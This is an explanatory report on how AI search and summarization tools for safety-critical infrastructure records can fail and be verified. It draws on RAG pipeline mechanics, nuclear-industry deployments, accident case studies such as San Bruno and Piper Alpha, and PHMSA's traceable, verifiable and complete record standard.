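# Verifying AI tools that search, summarize and update safety-critical infrastructure records

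## Safety-critical records and the AI tools that now read them

A safety-critical record is a document or database entry that, if wrong, could lead to a decision that injures people. Operators of pipelines, nuclear plants, railways, bridges, dams and buildings hold huge numbers of these records, many older than anyone on the staff. In the last few years, some operators have begun using language models, the kind of AI that reads and writes text, to search and summarize them. Verifying such a tool means checking its results against the source records, which are the original or controlled documents a value comes from, rather than copies, extracts or other summaries.

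Safety-critical records take several forms. An as-built drawing shows what the builders installed, which often differs slightly from the design, and crews use it to decide where to dig or cut. A pressure test report supports the pressure at which an operator may later run a pipe. An inspection report gives the crack length or wall thickness measured on a certain day, and an engineer uses it to decide whether a bridge stays open or a repair can wait. A permit to work confirms that someone has cut the power or drained the line before a crew opens the equipment. An asset register is the master list of equipment, which staff use to order spare parts and identify machines covered by a manufacturer's defect notice. For nuclear plants, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which helped develop one of the AI tools described below, adds engineering evaluations, maintenance records and plant procedures to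 this list.

In most of these cases, the person making a decision cannot inspect the equipment directly, because the pipe is underground, the weld is inside concrete, or the reactor is running. They have to rely on the record, and an error in it can go unnoticed for decades until somebody acts on it. Such errors contributed to the 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, among other disasters.

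### Finding, answering, changing

AI tools do up to three jobs with these records: finding them, answering questions or writing summaries from them, and changing them. Keeping these jobs separate is useful because how far an error spreads depends on the job.

A tool that only finds records gives the worker a list of documents to read. An irrelevant record on the list wastes a minute. Leaving out a relevant record is the dangerous mistake, because nothing on the screen shows that it is missing.

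A tool that answers questions writes new text, which workers may read instead of the record itself. Someone in a hurry may read "tested to 720 psi" and never open the test form. The search can still miss records, and the answer can also misstate the records that the search found.

A tool that changes records might fill in an asset register from scanned drawings or merge two entries that look like duplicates. Its errors reach people who never used the tool and have no reason to suspect a mistake, and later searches return the wrong entry as if it were evidence.

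These distinctions are less clear in practice. An AI-drafted filing becomes a record as soon as someone submits it. *AI-Assisted Knowledge Access for Legacy Enterprise Asset Management in Energy Operations* (Mercier, de Costa and colleagues, 2026) describes a question-answering assistant at the utility Ontario Power Generation and already suggests that other teams could build workflow automation on the same search layer.

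### How a question becomes an answer

Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a document collection and a language model then answers from the passages found. The model usually has not been trained on the plant's own records, so its answers depend heavily on which passages the search returns.

de Costa, Anwar and colleagues (2026), in *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval*, give an unusually candid account of one such system, also at Ontario Power Generation. Their collection consists of filings to the provincial energy regulator and not of equipment records, but the steps are the same. Suppose an engineer asks, "At what pressure did we last test segment 12?" The files hold two typed forms, one from 1968 showing 680 psi and one from 1991 showing 720 psi, so the right answer is 720.

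1. Someone scans the paper. Two pages stick together, or the back of the form stays unscanned. At Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, many of the documents reached PDF by way of microfiche, according to Utility Dive, so the scan is a copy of a copy before any AI touches it.
2. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns the image of the page into machine-readable text. A worn "720" comes out as "120", or a table loses its columns. De Costa and colleagues treat the quality of this step as a ceiling on everything after it. Drawings and charts suffer most: the first version of their system left visual content out altogether.
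3. The software splits the text into passages. In the Ontario system these run to 500–800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), which is about a page. A cut in the wrong place separates the heading "Segment 12" from the pressure in the table beneath it.
4. An embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. This is a weakness with engineering forms. The test reports for segment 12 and segment 21 differ by a couple of characters, and their lists may nearly coincide.
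5. The search compares the question with every passage. De Costa and colleagues combine two scores, S = α × S(meaning) + (1 − α) × S(keywords), where α lies between 0 and 1 and sets the balance. With too much weight on meaning, segment 21 slips in. With too much on keywords, the search misses a form headed "strength test" because the engineer typed "pressure". Filters on date or document type can also shut out the right form if someone labelled it wrongly.
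6. A further model ranks the candidates by comparing each one with the question more closely. Only the top of the list goes forward, 15,000 to 25,000 tokens in Ontario's first version. If the 1991 form lands just below the cut and the 1968 form just above it, the language model never receives the right number.
7. The language model writes the answer. It can take a figure from the neighbouring row, present the 1968 test as the latest, or fill a gap with something plausible. Supplying more pages is no cure. De Costa and colleagues report that answers can get worse as irrelevant text accumulates around the relevant facts, an effect they call "context rot".
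8. The tool attaches a citation. The link may lead to a document about segment 12 that doesn't contain the figure, or to a revision that a later one has replaced.

Small error rates compound over eight steps. If each step succeeded 98% of the time and failures were independent, the whole chain would succeed about 85% of the time. Real failures are not independent, so this figure is only illustrative, but it shows why a good score on one step, such as OCR or search, doesn't establish that the final answer is correct.

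With a fixed chain like this, the same question always brings up the same passages, so a tester can repeat a failure and trace it. But the chain searches only once. In newer "agentic" versions, the language model runs its own searches, rewords them when the results look poor, and opens a whole document when the passages point to it. Ontario's logs record 67 passage searches and 7 full-document reads. De Costa and colleagues count all six logged runs on the regulatory filings as successful, though they have not yet compared the versions on the same questions. The newer design helps with questions whose answers are scattered across several documents. It also adds another place where errors can occur. In the most advanced version, helper models read the documents and pass only a summary to the main model, which may then write its answer without having received the source text.

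### Recall, precision, faithfulness and coverage

Four measures describe how well such a system works, two for the search and two for the text it produces. In an example that illustrates all four, an engineer asks for every repair to segment 12, and the files contain five records, one for each repair.

The search returns four records, three about segment 12 and one about segment 21. Recall is the share of all relevant records that the search returns, here three of five, or 60%. Precision is the share of returned records that are relevant, here three of four, or 75%. The engineer can estimate precision by reading the four results but can't work out recall from them, because that requires knowing about the two relevant records the search missed.

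The tool then writes, "Crews repaired segment 12 in 1994 and in 2003, and the 2003 repair used a steel sleeve." The records contain both dates but not the sleeve. Faithfulness is the degree to which an answer contains only information from its sources. Two of the three claims here are in the records, so faithfulness, counted by claims, is 67%. Coverage is the share of the required facts that a summary includes. The engineer asked for all five repairs and the summary includes two, so coverage is 40%. If the clerk who typed the 1994 record got the year wrong, the answer would be wrong too, but its faithfulness would still be 67%.

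Researchers compute the two text measures in a similar way. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026), a study of a system for staff at a particle accelerator, checks each answer for required facts (6.3 on average) and separately breaks the answer into claims to test its faithfulness. Language models judge the answers, and one round of testing five systems on 50 questions takes about 5,000 model calls.

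An answer can be correct even when the retrieved evidence does not fully support it. In *LLM-Guided Planning for Multi-hop Reasoning over Multimodal Nuclear Regulatory Documents* (2026), this was true of 38 of 200 answers. A safety reviewer who has to show where a figure came from could not use such an answer as it stands.

### What operators have put into use

The best-documented deployments are in nuclear power. In November 2024 Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), which runs the Diablo Canyon plant, announced it would install Neutron Enterprise, a search tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon. Nuclear News' *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* (2024) called it the first on-site generative AI at a US nuclear plant. The software runs on the plant's own hardware with no cloud connection, to keep sensitive documents on site.

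The Markup's 2025 article *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* described PG&E's plan for a staged rollout. The first users searched only public documents from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US safety regulator. PG&E planned to add searching and summarizing of the plant's internal records in the third quarter of that year. Estimates of how much there is to search range from millions of pages, according to Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, in Utility Dive, to over 2 billion, according to a later report in Nuclear Engineering International.

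In August 2026 Atomic Canyon followed with NIVA, the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, and offered it to the whole US nuclear fleet after a six-month pilot. Early users included Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026). NIVA has two parts so far. The Knowledge Assistant answers plain-language questions from NRC guides and industry standards, and the Operating Experience Assistant searches reports of past events and faults across the industry. Both use information shared across the industry, while Neutron connects to a single station's licensing documents, maintenance history and engineering records. An error about the condition of a particular valve is therefore more likely to come from Neutron or a similar tool.

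Three industry bodies helped to develop NIVA, and each leads one assistant, according to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026). The Nuclear Energy Institute, a trade association, leads the Knowledge Assistant. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sets standards for plants, leads the assistant for operating experience. EPRI leads the troubleshooting assistant, which is still in development.

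*IEEE Spectrum* reported in October 2026 that AI had been offered to nearly all of the 94 US reactors that year and accepted at most of them. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes the report at length. According to the report, Nuclearn, a rival start-up whose products search plant data and speed up regulatory paperwork, has more than 65 US partners. Southern Nuclear has instead adopted agents on Microsoft's Copilot for work ranging from communications to engineering and licensing, according to the American Nuclear Society's *AI at work*.

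PG&E's Maureen Zawalick calls Neutron a "copilot", not a "decision-maker", and Lauderdale told The Markup there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running a nuclear plant right now. *IEEE Spectrum* likewise found that the NIVA and Nuclearn models work under human supervision and are kept well away from plant operations.

That boundary is real, but it only covers control of the plant, and records still influence decisions. The boundary may also move. Tamara Kneese of the research group Data & Society granted that AI could make document retrieval more efficient, but told The Markup that she didn't trust its use to stop there. The troubleshooting assistant partly supports her concern. Nuclear Engineering International expects it to suggest likely points of equipment failure and guide staff through a diagnosis step by step, with citations to check before anyone acts.

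### The case for using them

Searching plant records is currently slow. Zawalick told The Markup that Diablo Canyon staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures, the equivalent of seven or eight full-time jobs. She told Utility Dive that researching a single operational problem can take "hours or days of work" before anyone starts on a solution. Search time matters for safety as well as cost, because an engineer who needs two days to find every earlier failure of a pump may settle for those found in the first hour.

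The skilled nuclear workforce is also shrinking quickly, according to the *IEEE Spectrum* report. Lauderdale, who sells the product, argued in Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* that the industry cannot expand without AI to help its existing workers do more. The Ontario pilot gives his claim some support. Mercier and colleagues found that expert users navigated the old asset-management software with memorized screen codes, and that newcomers gained more from the assistant. Median task time fell from 14.2 to 8.3 minutes, and the share of tasks completed without calling an expert rose from 58% to 76%. Only nine people took part, so the higher completion share amounts to roughly two more people managing alone.

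Lauderdale also argues that document search carries little risk because a worker who fails to find something can still search the old way. This holds only when the worker knows that the search has failed. An engineer who gets three of five repair records sees what looks like a successful search and has no reason to search again. The Markup similarly noted that Neutron's summaries could be wrong but would not alter the documents themselves, which is true but helps only those who open the documents.

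The state-appointed Diablo Canyon Independent Safety Committee looked into Neutron and had no safety concerns. It made its fact-finding visits in December 2024 and January 2025, months before the planned extension to internal records, so its conclusion covers a narrower tool than the one PG&E intended.

### What the makers have published about accuracy

Atomic Canyon (2024) announced with Oak Ridge that, on a test drawn from real users' queries, its search model placed the correct result in the top ten about 98% of the time and in the top five about 93%. The model card for Atomic Canyon's *fermi-1024* gives ranking scores of 0.72 and 0.74 for two versions on the company's own nuclear test, against 0.64 for a general search model, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ordering. These are good results for questions with one right document. They are weak evidence of how well the model would handle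 a request for every repair to segment 12, where the fifth record matters as much as the first, and no evidence about the text that a language model then writes.

There seems to be no public error rate for that text. The reports on NIVA's launch in World Nuclear News, Axios and Nuclear Engineering International don't give one. Nuclear Engineering International says field-testing at Diablo Canyon proved the AI could handle nuclear jargon without "dangerous errors", but gives no numbers to support this. It also says the models were trained only on nuclear documents, but the company's model card lists MS MARCO, a general search dataset, as training data.

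Atomic Canyon has acknowledged the gap. *Atomic Canyon partners with INL on AI benchmarks* (Nuclear News, 2025) reports that in September 2025 the company agreed with Idaho National Laboratory to build the first comprehensive public benchmark for RAG systems and language models in nuclear work, and gave itself six months to do it. NIVA launched eleven months after the agreement, and coverage of the launch mentions no benchmark results.

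The Ontario pilot is again the closest thing to a published measurement from a working utility. Its questions were mostly about where to find things in the asset-management software and how to carry out procedures there, which made them easier than questions about the condition of a pipe. On 30 test questions, precision among the top five results rose from 56% with manual search to 72% with the assistant. Mercier and colleagues did not report recall. Reviewers accepted the sourcing of 16 out of 20 answers, up from 12, but the sample is so small that the difference could easily be chance. Users' confidence rose from 2.9 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, even though one answer in five still lacked a source that the reviewers would accept.

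## How record errors contributed to disasters

Six accidents between 1988 and 2022 illustrate five kinds of record failure: a wrong entry, an existing record that nobody found, a record left out of the working papers, an asset that nobody properly entered in the register, and a warning that people lost or ignored over years of reviews. In each accident, the record failure was only one of several causes. At Carmont in Scotland, the investigators doubted that a correct record would have prevented the accident. None of the operators had an AI tool of the kind now on sale, so any view of what one would have done is a judgement based on how such tools work.

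### A wrong entry: San Bruno, 2010

PG&E's Line 132 carried high-pressure gas from a terminal in Milpitas, California, to San Francisco. When the company relocated part of the line in 1956, its crews installed a piece of pipe whose lengthwise seam was partly welded. Decades later, PG&E's geographic information system (GIS), the map database that served as its main source on pipe design and construction, listed the pipe as seamless.

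An engineer who reads "seamless" in the pipe's record has no reason to order a test for seam flaws. PG&E chose external corrosion direct assessment for this stretch, a method for finding corrosion on the outside of the pipe, and the bad weld stayed in service for 54 years.

On September 9, 2010, electrical work at Milpitas went wrong and a pressure-regulating valve opened fully. Pressure in the line rose to about 386 psi, according to the California Public Utilities Commission, the state regulator. The seam tore open in a residential part of San Bruno, and the escaping gas caught fire. The explosion threw a 28-foot section of pipe 100 feet from the crater. In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates pipeline and transport accidents, reported that eight people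 died and 38 homes burned down.

PG&E then told the investigators that the failed pipe was seamless, because its database listed it that way, although the split seam was visible in the wreckage. *Report and Testimony of Margaret Felts* (Felts, 2012), an engineering review for the state commission's staff, uses this episode to introduce a much longer list of bad data. PG&E had built the GIS from older survey sheets, which its staff had copied from paper, and could not find any procedure for checking either round of copying. When the commission's staff asked how many miles of pipeline had at least one assumed or unknown value in these records, PG&E answered about 5,324, its entire transmission network.

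One survey sheet listed a gas pressure test of the failed segment in 1961. PG&E had no record of the test. It believed the entry came from a report it had filed in 1968, but that report dated the segment to 1948, eight years before crews installed it. Even after the explosion, a PG&E summary for the NTSB listed 479 feet of seamless 30-inch pipe in the 1956 project, though, as Felts pointed out, nobody has ever made seamless pipe that wide.

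The records' role in the explosion is disputed. Felts concluded that the explosion "may have been prevented" by good recordkeeping. She argued that if PG&E had tracked the pipe it salvaged and reused, it would not have chosen a piece that failed its own specifications. She was giving evidence for the regulator's staff in a penalty case, and her wording is suitably cautious. The NTSB listed poor quality control in 1956 as the first cause, since the defect was visible when the crew installed the pipe, and PG&E's later failure to detect it as the second. It also blamed regulators for exempting old pipelines from pressure tests that would probably have exposed the defect.

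PG&E (2012) replied that any faults in its risk ranking had made no difference, because it had given Line 132 high priority and assessed it early. This reply addresses the timing of the assessment but not the choice of method, since an early inspection for corrosion can still miss a bad weld. PG&E also defended its method, but the NTSB told it to choose assessments that cover every threat to a segment, particularly flaws in materials and construction.

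In 1988 a flawed seam weld leaked on the same line, nine miles south of the later explosion. PG&E listed the cause as unknown and sent the records to its accounting files, according to IBEW 1245's *Feds question transmission safety* (2011), a union site's account of the NTSB findings. In 2006 PG&E staff compiled a list of 13 past leaks on the line but could establish the cause of only one, Felts found.

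A RAG tool would almost certainly have repeated the main error. Asked about the seam on this segment, it would have answered "seamless" and linked to the GIS entry. The answer would have been faithful to the record and the citation valid, even though the pipe was defective. A tool that could write to other databases might have made things worse by copying the entry into them. An engineer who later found the same value in three places might have taken this as confirmation.

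Comparing the entry with its source record would have exposed the problem but not supplied the right value, because PG&E never found a document showing where the failed piece came from. The entry should have been "unknown". The NTSB therefore told PG&E to look for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" records and to pressure-test pipe that lacked them. A simple rule rejecting any entry that combines "seamless" with a 30-inch diameter would also have exposed the problem, without a language model.

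AI could have been more useful with the paper files. By September 2011 PG&E had scanned more than 2.2 million job-file documents, but as images without searchable text. Felts wrote that someone would have had to open every page to find reused pipe. OCR and a decent search tool would have greatly reduced that work, and might have found the old weld reports that showed bad seams on pipe PG&E later reused.

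### A record nobody found: Piper Alpha, 1988

The record at Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, was correct and only a few hours old. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, published his findings in 1990.

The platform had two pumps for condensate, a flammable liquid that separates from natural gas. On July 6, 1988, the day shift had taken pump A out of service for maintenance. Under a separate permit, a contractor's crew had removed the pump's pressure safety valve for testing and closed the pipe with a blind flange, a metal disc bolted over the end. They did not refit the valve before the shift ended, so they suspended the permit until the next day. Staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room.

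At about 9:45 p.m. pump B stopped and the crew could not restart it. Without a condensate pump they would soon have had to shut down production. The night shift knew about the permit for pump A's own maintenance and that this work had not really begun, so the pump seemed fit to use, but they did not know about the valve. When they began to return pump A to service, condensate escaped at the flange, which was not leak-tight, and exploded at about 10 p.m. The explosion and the fires that followed killed 167 people.

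Some of those who took part in the restart died, so Cullen had to reconstruct it from survivors' evidence and technical tests. He concluded that the night shift did not know the valve was missing because the day shift had not told them at handover and the permit system had not worked as it should. Many of the deaths had further causes. The platform's fire walls could not withstand an explosion, the fire pumps did not start, and neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into connected pipelines after the fire began.

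An AI search tool might have caught this error, but only if someone had entered the valve's permit into the system within about four hours and the search had connected the valve to the pump. Many document collections update their search index overnight, which would have been too late. If a permit lists only the valve's number, a search for "pump A" can miss it and return only the pump's permit, which is in effect all the control room staff found.

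The danger is greater with a tool that writes answers. Asked "Is there any open work on pump A?", it could have replied that the only permit was for maintenance that had not started. An operator under pressure to restart production would have found that more reassuring than a pile of paper forms. A tool used for this purpose therefore needs to be tested on whether it finds all the relevant records for linked equipment, and an empty or short result should never count as permission to start a machine.

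### A record left out of the working papers: Merrimack Valley, 2018

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts, part of the utility group NiSource, was replacing an old cast-iron gas main in the city of Lawrence with a plastic one. A regulator station about half a mile from the work reduced the gas pressure from about 75 psi to about half a psi for use in homes. Its two regulators, one of them a backup, each measured the pressure in the street main through a small pipe called a sensing line. Both sensing lines were still attached to the old main.

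On September 13, 2018, the crew cut off the old main, as their work package instructed. Pressure in the disconnected pipe fell, and both regulators responded by opening fully, which sent high-pressure gas into homes. The fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to hospital, according to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

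The engineer who planned the job had relied largely on the company's GIS, though he also had drawings of the station's pipes and valves. Neither source included the sensing lines, so the work package contained no step for moving them.

NiSource gave the NTSB a list of ten sources of information about such stations, and six of them contained sensing-line locations. Four of the six were sets of files, maps and books at the Lawrence operations center, where the engineer was based. The fifth was an electronic archive of completed projects, and the sixth was a set of books that technicians from the measurement and regulation department, which maintained the regulators, carried in their vehicles. A supervisor in the department told investigators that staff called their old books "our bibles". Staff were no longer supposed to have the books, but he had sometimes found them more current than the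 new drawings.

Several people also knew that the lines had to move. In October 2016 the local construction leader mentioned it in an e-mail to the measurement and regulation department, but the recipient later left the company. The construction leader signed the project's safety reviews before and after that e-mail without objecting that the step was missing. Nobody from measurement and regulation signed the reviews, because that department's signature was optional on the form. By 2018 almost everyone on the project had been replaced.

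The NTSB found that poor planning, documentation and recordkeeping had led to the omission, and named weak engineering management as the probable cause. It rejected NiSource's claim that the city's long suspension of the work had contributed, since the same work package would have caused the same accident two years earlier. The system's design contributed, because one mistake could disable both regulators at once. A nearly identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

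A utility might now use a language model to draft a work package. Given only the GIS and the station drawings, the model would have written a well-organized document with the same omission. A reviewer could have checked every sentence against those two sources and found nothing wrong, because faithfulness tests do not detect that a relevant source was left out.

A search across all ten sources could have done better if the company had first scanned the paper files and the technicians' books. Staff called the same pipes "sensing lines", "control lines" and "static lines". The 2016 e-mail used only "static lines", so a keyword search for "sensing line" would have missed it, while a search by meaning might have found it. Somebody would still have had to ask the right question. "What is connected to the main we are about to abandon?" would probably have worked, but "Give me the drawings for this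 street" probably would not have.

A company notice from 2015 would have been a harder test. It required the company to consult measurement and regulation staff on any excavation within 25 feet of a regulator station with sensing lines. The crew was working more than 2,000 feet away, so a tool could have correctly answered that the notice did not apply. But an answer limited to that rule would have left out the one passage the engineer needed, a warning that cutting a regulator off from its sensing line could cause a "catastrophic event", as it did here.

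By May 2019, less than eight months after the accident, NiSource had located and mapped the sensing lines at all 2,072 of its low-pressure regulator runs. This suggests that mapping them had never been especially hard.

### An asset missing from the register: Carmont, 2020

On May 13, 2020, two maintenance workers inspected a drain beside the railway at Carmont, in Aberdeenshire. They looked at a nearby access chamber and every part of the drain listed in Ellipse, the maintenance database of the track owner, Network Rail, and saw no problems. But Ellipse listed only the lowest part of the drain. The rest climbed a steep slope and then ran for 306 metres along the edge of a field.

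The gap began with a survey in 2011 and 2012. The surveyors visited while the contractor, Carillion, was still building the drain, and they recorded only what was there. They entered the open end of an unfinished pipe as an inlet, which made the partial record look complete. Network Rail's procedures required staff to add the rest when construction ended, but nobody did. The UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's report, *Derailment of a passenger train at Carmont, Aberdeenshire* (2022), found no evidence that Network Rail had inspected the upper drain after March 2013.

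On August 12, 2020, about 50 millimetres of rain fell at Carmont in just over three hours. The water washed gravel from the steep section onto the track. A passenger train hit the gravel at 73 mph, derailed and struck the side of a bridge. The driver, the conductor and a passenger died, and the other six people on board were injured.

RAIB did not conclude that the missing entry caused these deaths. Carillion had built a low earth bank that was not in the design, and this bank channelled a large flow of water onto one short stretch of gravel. The bank stood outside the railway's land, and gorse soon covered it. An inspector would probably have seen some minor erosion without discovering its cause. RAIB found no evidence that an inspection would have changed the outcome, though it could not rule this out entirely. It still called the absence of inspections a matter "of great concern".

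The missing as-built drawings may have mattered more. Carillion should have supplied them for the project's health and safety file, but neither the drawings nor the file has been found. Preparing the drawings could have led someone to notice how far the drain differed from its design. RAIB thought that having them in an archive would probably have changed nothing by itself, because maintenance staff would have had no reason to open them. Train control also contributed, because staff knew of four landslips and floods within 11 miles but no rule required them to slow the train.

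Network Rail's records had gaps beyond Carmont. When RAIB asked about 11 drainage schemes completed in Scotland between 2014 and 2019, Network Rail found that five had never been entered in the maintenance database. It also held health and safety files for only 16 of the 48 to 64 Carillion projects from 2012 that should have had one. RAIB recommended a search for other unregistered works. That search was still unfinished almost five years after the accident, according to *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2025), an update from the UK rail regulator. The regulator had accepted that some details from the missing files "will never be recovered".

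If a manager had asked an AI assistant in June 2020 when the Carmont drain was last inspected, it could have answered "May 13, 2020, no problems found". This would have matched the Ellipse database exactly but been false for almost the whole length of the drain, because the database covered only one end of it. Better search within Ellipse could not have helped, because Ellipse contained nothing more about the drain. A summary would probably have made the gap harder to notice, because a phrase like "the Carmont drain" implies that the record covers all of it.

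Finding an unregistered asset requires comparing the register with another source. Network Rail worked out which safety files ought to exist by going through its purchase orders. A language model could do much of this matching by comparing orders, contracts and drawings with the register and listing any asset that has no entry. It would produce false alarms, but a person could dismiss those with little effort, and each correct result would be an asset that nobody is inspecting.

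A tool that read incoming letters might also have helped. In April 2016 the landowner's agent wrote to Network Rail's property division about another matter and added that nobody seemed to have maintained the drain for years. There is no evidence that anyone replied. The silting he described had nothing to do with the later washout, but RAIB concluded that a proper response would have revealed that the drain was missing from the database. Even with all of these comparisons, someone eventually has to inspect the slope in person.

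### A warning lost or ignored: Oroville, 2017, and Fern Hollow, 2022

Geology reports clearly documented poor rock under both spillways of Oroville Dam, the tallest dam in the United States, but the original designers and builders did not deal with it properly. Although the reports were still on file, every later review of the dam described the foundation as good-quality rock, according to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), the outside experts who investigated the failure.

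The dam had been reviewed many times. FERC (2018), a panel report for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees the dam, examined annual inspections, five-yearly safety reports and a series of sessions between 2004 and 2014 at which experts tried to work out how the dam might fail. Staff also came to take physical signs of trouble less seriously. The concrete of the main spillway cracked almost as soon as it was finished, and a lot of water ran through the drains beneath it. Staff at first thought this unusual, but they came to regard it as normal and kept patching the concrete.

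On February 7, 2017, while the spillway was in use, water got through the cracks and joints and lifted part of the slab. The fast-flowing water tore away the weak rock underneath. Because everyone had relied on the description of the rock as good, nobody had expected erosion on this scale. Managers limited the flow down the damaged spillway, partly to protect the power station from flooding, and the lake rose until it ran over the emergency spillway for the first time. The ground below that spillway also eroded rapidly. Officials ordered an evacuation that affected 180,000 people, as KQED's *Oroville Panel Says Dam Officials Missed Clues to Spillway Flaws* reported.

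By then the dam owner's engineers and geologists had recognized the poor rock and advised against letting the lake rise that far, but the managers went against their advice. The Independent Forensic Team therefore refused to name a single root cause and listed design weaknesses, worn concrete, cost pressure and overconfidence alongside the misread geology. It recommended, among other things, deeper periodic reviews of design and construction, based on complete records. The team had written in an earlier memo that it had seen no sign that anyone had ever done such a review of the main spillway, KQED reported.

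This kind of error is particularly dangerous with RAG. A search for "spillway foundation quality" could return ten passages from later reviews, all recent, clearly worded and in agreement. The old geology report uses a geologist's vocabulary and may exist only as a poor scan, so it could easily rank too low to be retrieved. The language model would then receive only passages that agree, and write a confident answer with ten citations. If an engineer used that answer in the next five-yearly report, later searches could return that report as further support. Ten reviews that repeat one another are one piece of evidence, and a tool can help only if it traces the claim back to the earliest document and shows it to the reader.

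At the Fern Hollow Bridge in Pittsburgh, by contrast, the warning was never lost. Inspectors made similar recommendations for maintenance and repair for more than 15 years, an NTSB engineer said, according to TribLive. The city installed steel cables as a temporary brace but did not make a permanent repair. ENR's *NTSB Faults Maintenance, Inspection Oversight for Fern Hollow Bridge Collapse* reported that the city also ignored advice to coat the legs against rust. On January 28, 2022, a corroded steel plate on one leg gave way and the bridge fell with a bus and several cars on it, seriously injuring at least two people.

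The NTSB attributed the corrosion to the city's failure to act on the inspection reports, but some of the records were also wrong. The inspectors had not identified all the fracture-critical members, the steel parts whose failure can bring down a bridge because nothing else can carry their load. The NTSB's *Maintenance and Oversight Failures Led to 2022 Pittsburgh Bridge Collapse* also reports errors in three main areas of the load rating, a calculation of how much weight the bridge could safely bear. Officials had set a limit of 26 tons in 2014, and the investigators said they should have lowered it again as the bridge decayed. The posted limit was therefore an unreliable basis for deciding to keep the bridge open.

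AI could easily have gone through 15 years of inspection reports here and listed every recommendation that kept coming back without a repair record to close it. The list would have made the pattern obvious to a new manager or a member of the city council, but it would not have paid for the repairs. The NTSB found that Pittsburgh lacked the staff and budget to maintain its bridges, as PublicSource (2024) reported. The city might well have failed to act on the list too, since it had already set aside so many inspection reports.

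A careless summary could have weakened the warning. "Routine maintenance recommended" fairly describes any single report in a series of inspection reports, but it omits that inspectors had been asking for the same work since the early 2000s. A tool would also have repeated the faulty load rating as fact, because finding the errors required redoing the calculation and looking at the steel.

### Matching the check to the failure

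Checking an AI tool's answers against the documents it was given would not have caught the main record failure in any of these accidents. Catching each kind of failure requires evidence from outside those documents.

| Record failure | Accident | Likely effect of an AI tool | Check needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong entry | San Bruno | Repeats the error with a valid citation | Compare the entry with its source record; reject physically impossible values |
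| Record not found | Piper Alpha | Misses it unless the index is current and links related equipment | Test recall with records known to exist, including those for connected parts |
| Record left out of working papers | Merrimack Valley | Drafts the same incomplete plan | List everything attached to the asset and have the staff who maintain it confirm the list |
| Asset missing from register | Carmont | Reports a partial inspection as a full one | Compare the register with purchase orders, drawings and the site itself |
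| Warning lost in later reviews | Oroville | Repeats the majority view | Trace the claim to the earliest document |
| Warning not acted on | Fern Hollow | Can list repeated warnings, but may also play them down | Track each warning until a named person closes it with evidence of the repair |

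## What a record must prove, and how to grade each AI use

After the San Bruno explosion, the NTSB told PG&E to look for "traceable, verifiable, and complete" (TVC) records of its pipes. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), the US pipeline regulator, has since made that phrase a legal standard. Operators must meet it to use old records to support a pipeline's maximum allowable operating pressure (MAOP), the highest pressure at which US rules let a gas pipeline segment run.

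PHMSA wrote the standard with paper archives in mind, but its definitions are exact enough to apply to a figure that a language model extracts from a scan. Most such figures don't meet the standard, and the reasons they fail help an operator decide how much checking each use of an AI tool needs.

### Traceable, verifiable and complete

PHMSA defined the three words in a 2012 Federal Register advisory and added worked examples when it issued its 2019 rule on gas transmission lines. Segment 12, the invented pipe from the earlier examples, can illustrate them. Its 1991 test form shows a pressure of 720 psi.

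A record is traceable if someone can clearly link it to original information about the pipe. Mill records, purchase requisitions and as-built documents can all qualify. The form for segment 12 must identify the stretch the crew tested, for example by mileposts or survey stations, or carry a work order number that someone can use to find that stretch. PHMSA also warned that records transcribed from an original may contain errors, and that in many cases operators should verify them with supporting documents.

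A record is verifiable if "complementary, but separate, documentation" confirms its information. In its examples, PHMSA pairs the contract specification for a pressure test with the pressure charts or field logs, and a purchase order for pipe with a laboratory test of a sample cut from the same segment. A signed witness statement can generally serve only as the complementary document, and the witness must have signed it at the time of the test. In 2012 PHMSA accepted a witness who had reason to be familiar with the test, but by 2019 it wanted a qualified person who had watched it.

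A complete record has a signature, date or other mark showing that it is final. For a pressure test, it should identify the segment, the people who ran the test, its duration, the test medium (such as water or gas), temperatures, accurate pressure readings and, where relevant, elevation. PHMSA's example of an incomplete record is one for a test that started, failed and was restarted, with no conclusive evidence that the pipe passed. If the operator cannot link a record to an individual segment, the record is not complete for that segment.

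PHMSA also says that a document counts as a record only if it is traceable, verifiable and complete. A filing cabinet full of test forms may therefore contain few records.

The Interstate Natural Gas Association of America, which represents pipeline companies, asked PHMSA to accept a record on its own and require a second only where the first was incomplete. The request is understandable, because only one document survives for much old pipe. PHMSA instead repeated its 2012 definition, and in its new examples independent records confirm the test form. PG&E's unsupported survey-sheet entry for a 1961 test shows that a single document can be very weak evidence.

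An earlier draft of the rule included a fourth word, "reliable". PHMSA removed it after its advisory committee pointed out that the NTSB had never used it and that changing the standard could disrupt work already under way. The three remaining words describe the evidence for a value but don't guarantee that the value is true.

The standard is also narrower than it sounds. PHMSA first proposed to apply it to every record that its gas pipeline rules require, but withdrew that general duty after industry objections. It now governs mainly the records that support pressure limits and certain strength calculations. The 2012 advisory gave operators of oil and other hazardous liquid pipelines the same guidance, and PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026), a July proposal on repair criteria, also addresses material properties and recordkeeping for those lines. TVC is voluntary for railway and dam operators.

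### What a missing record costs

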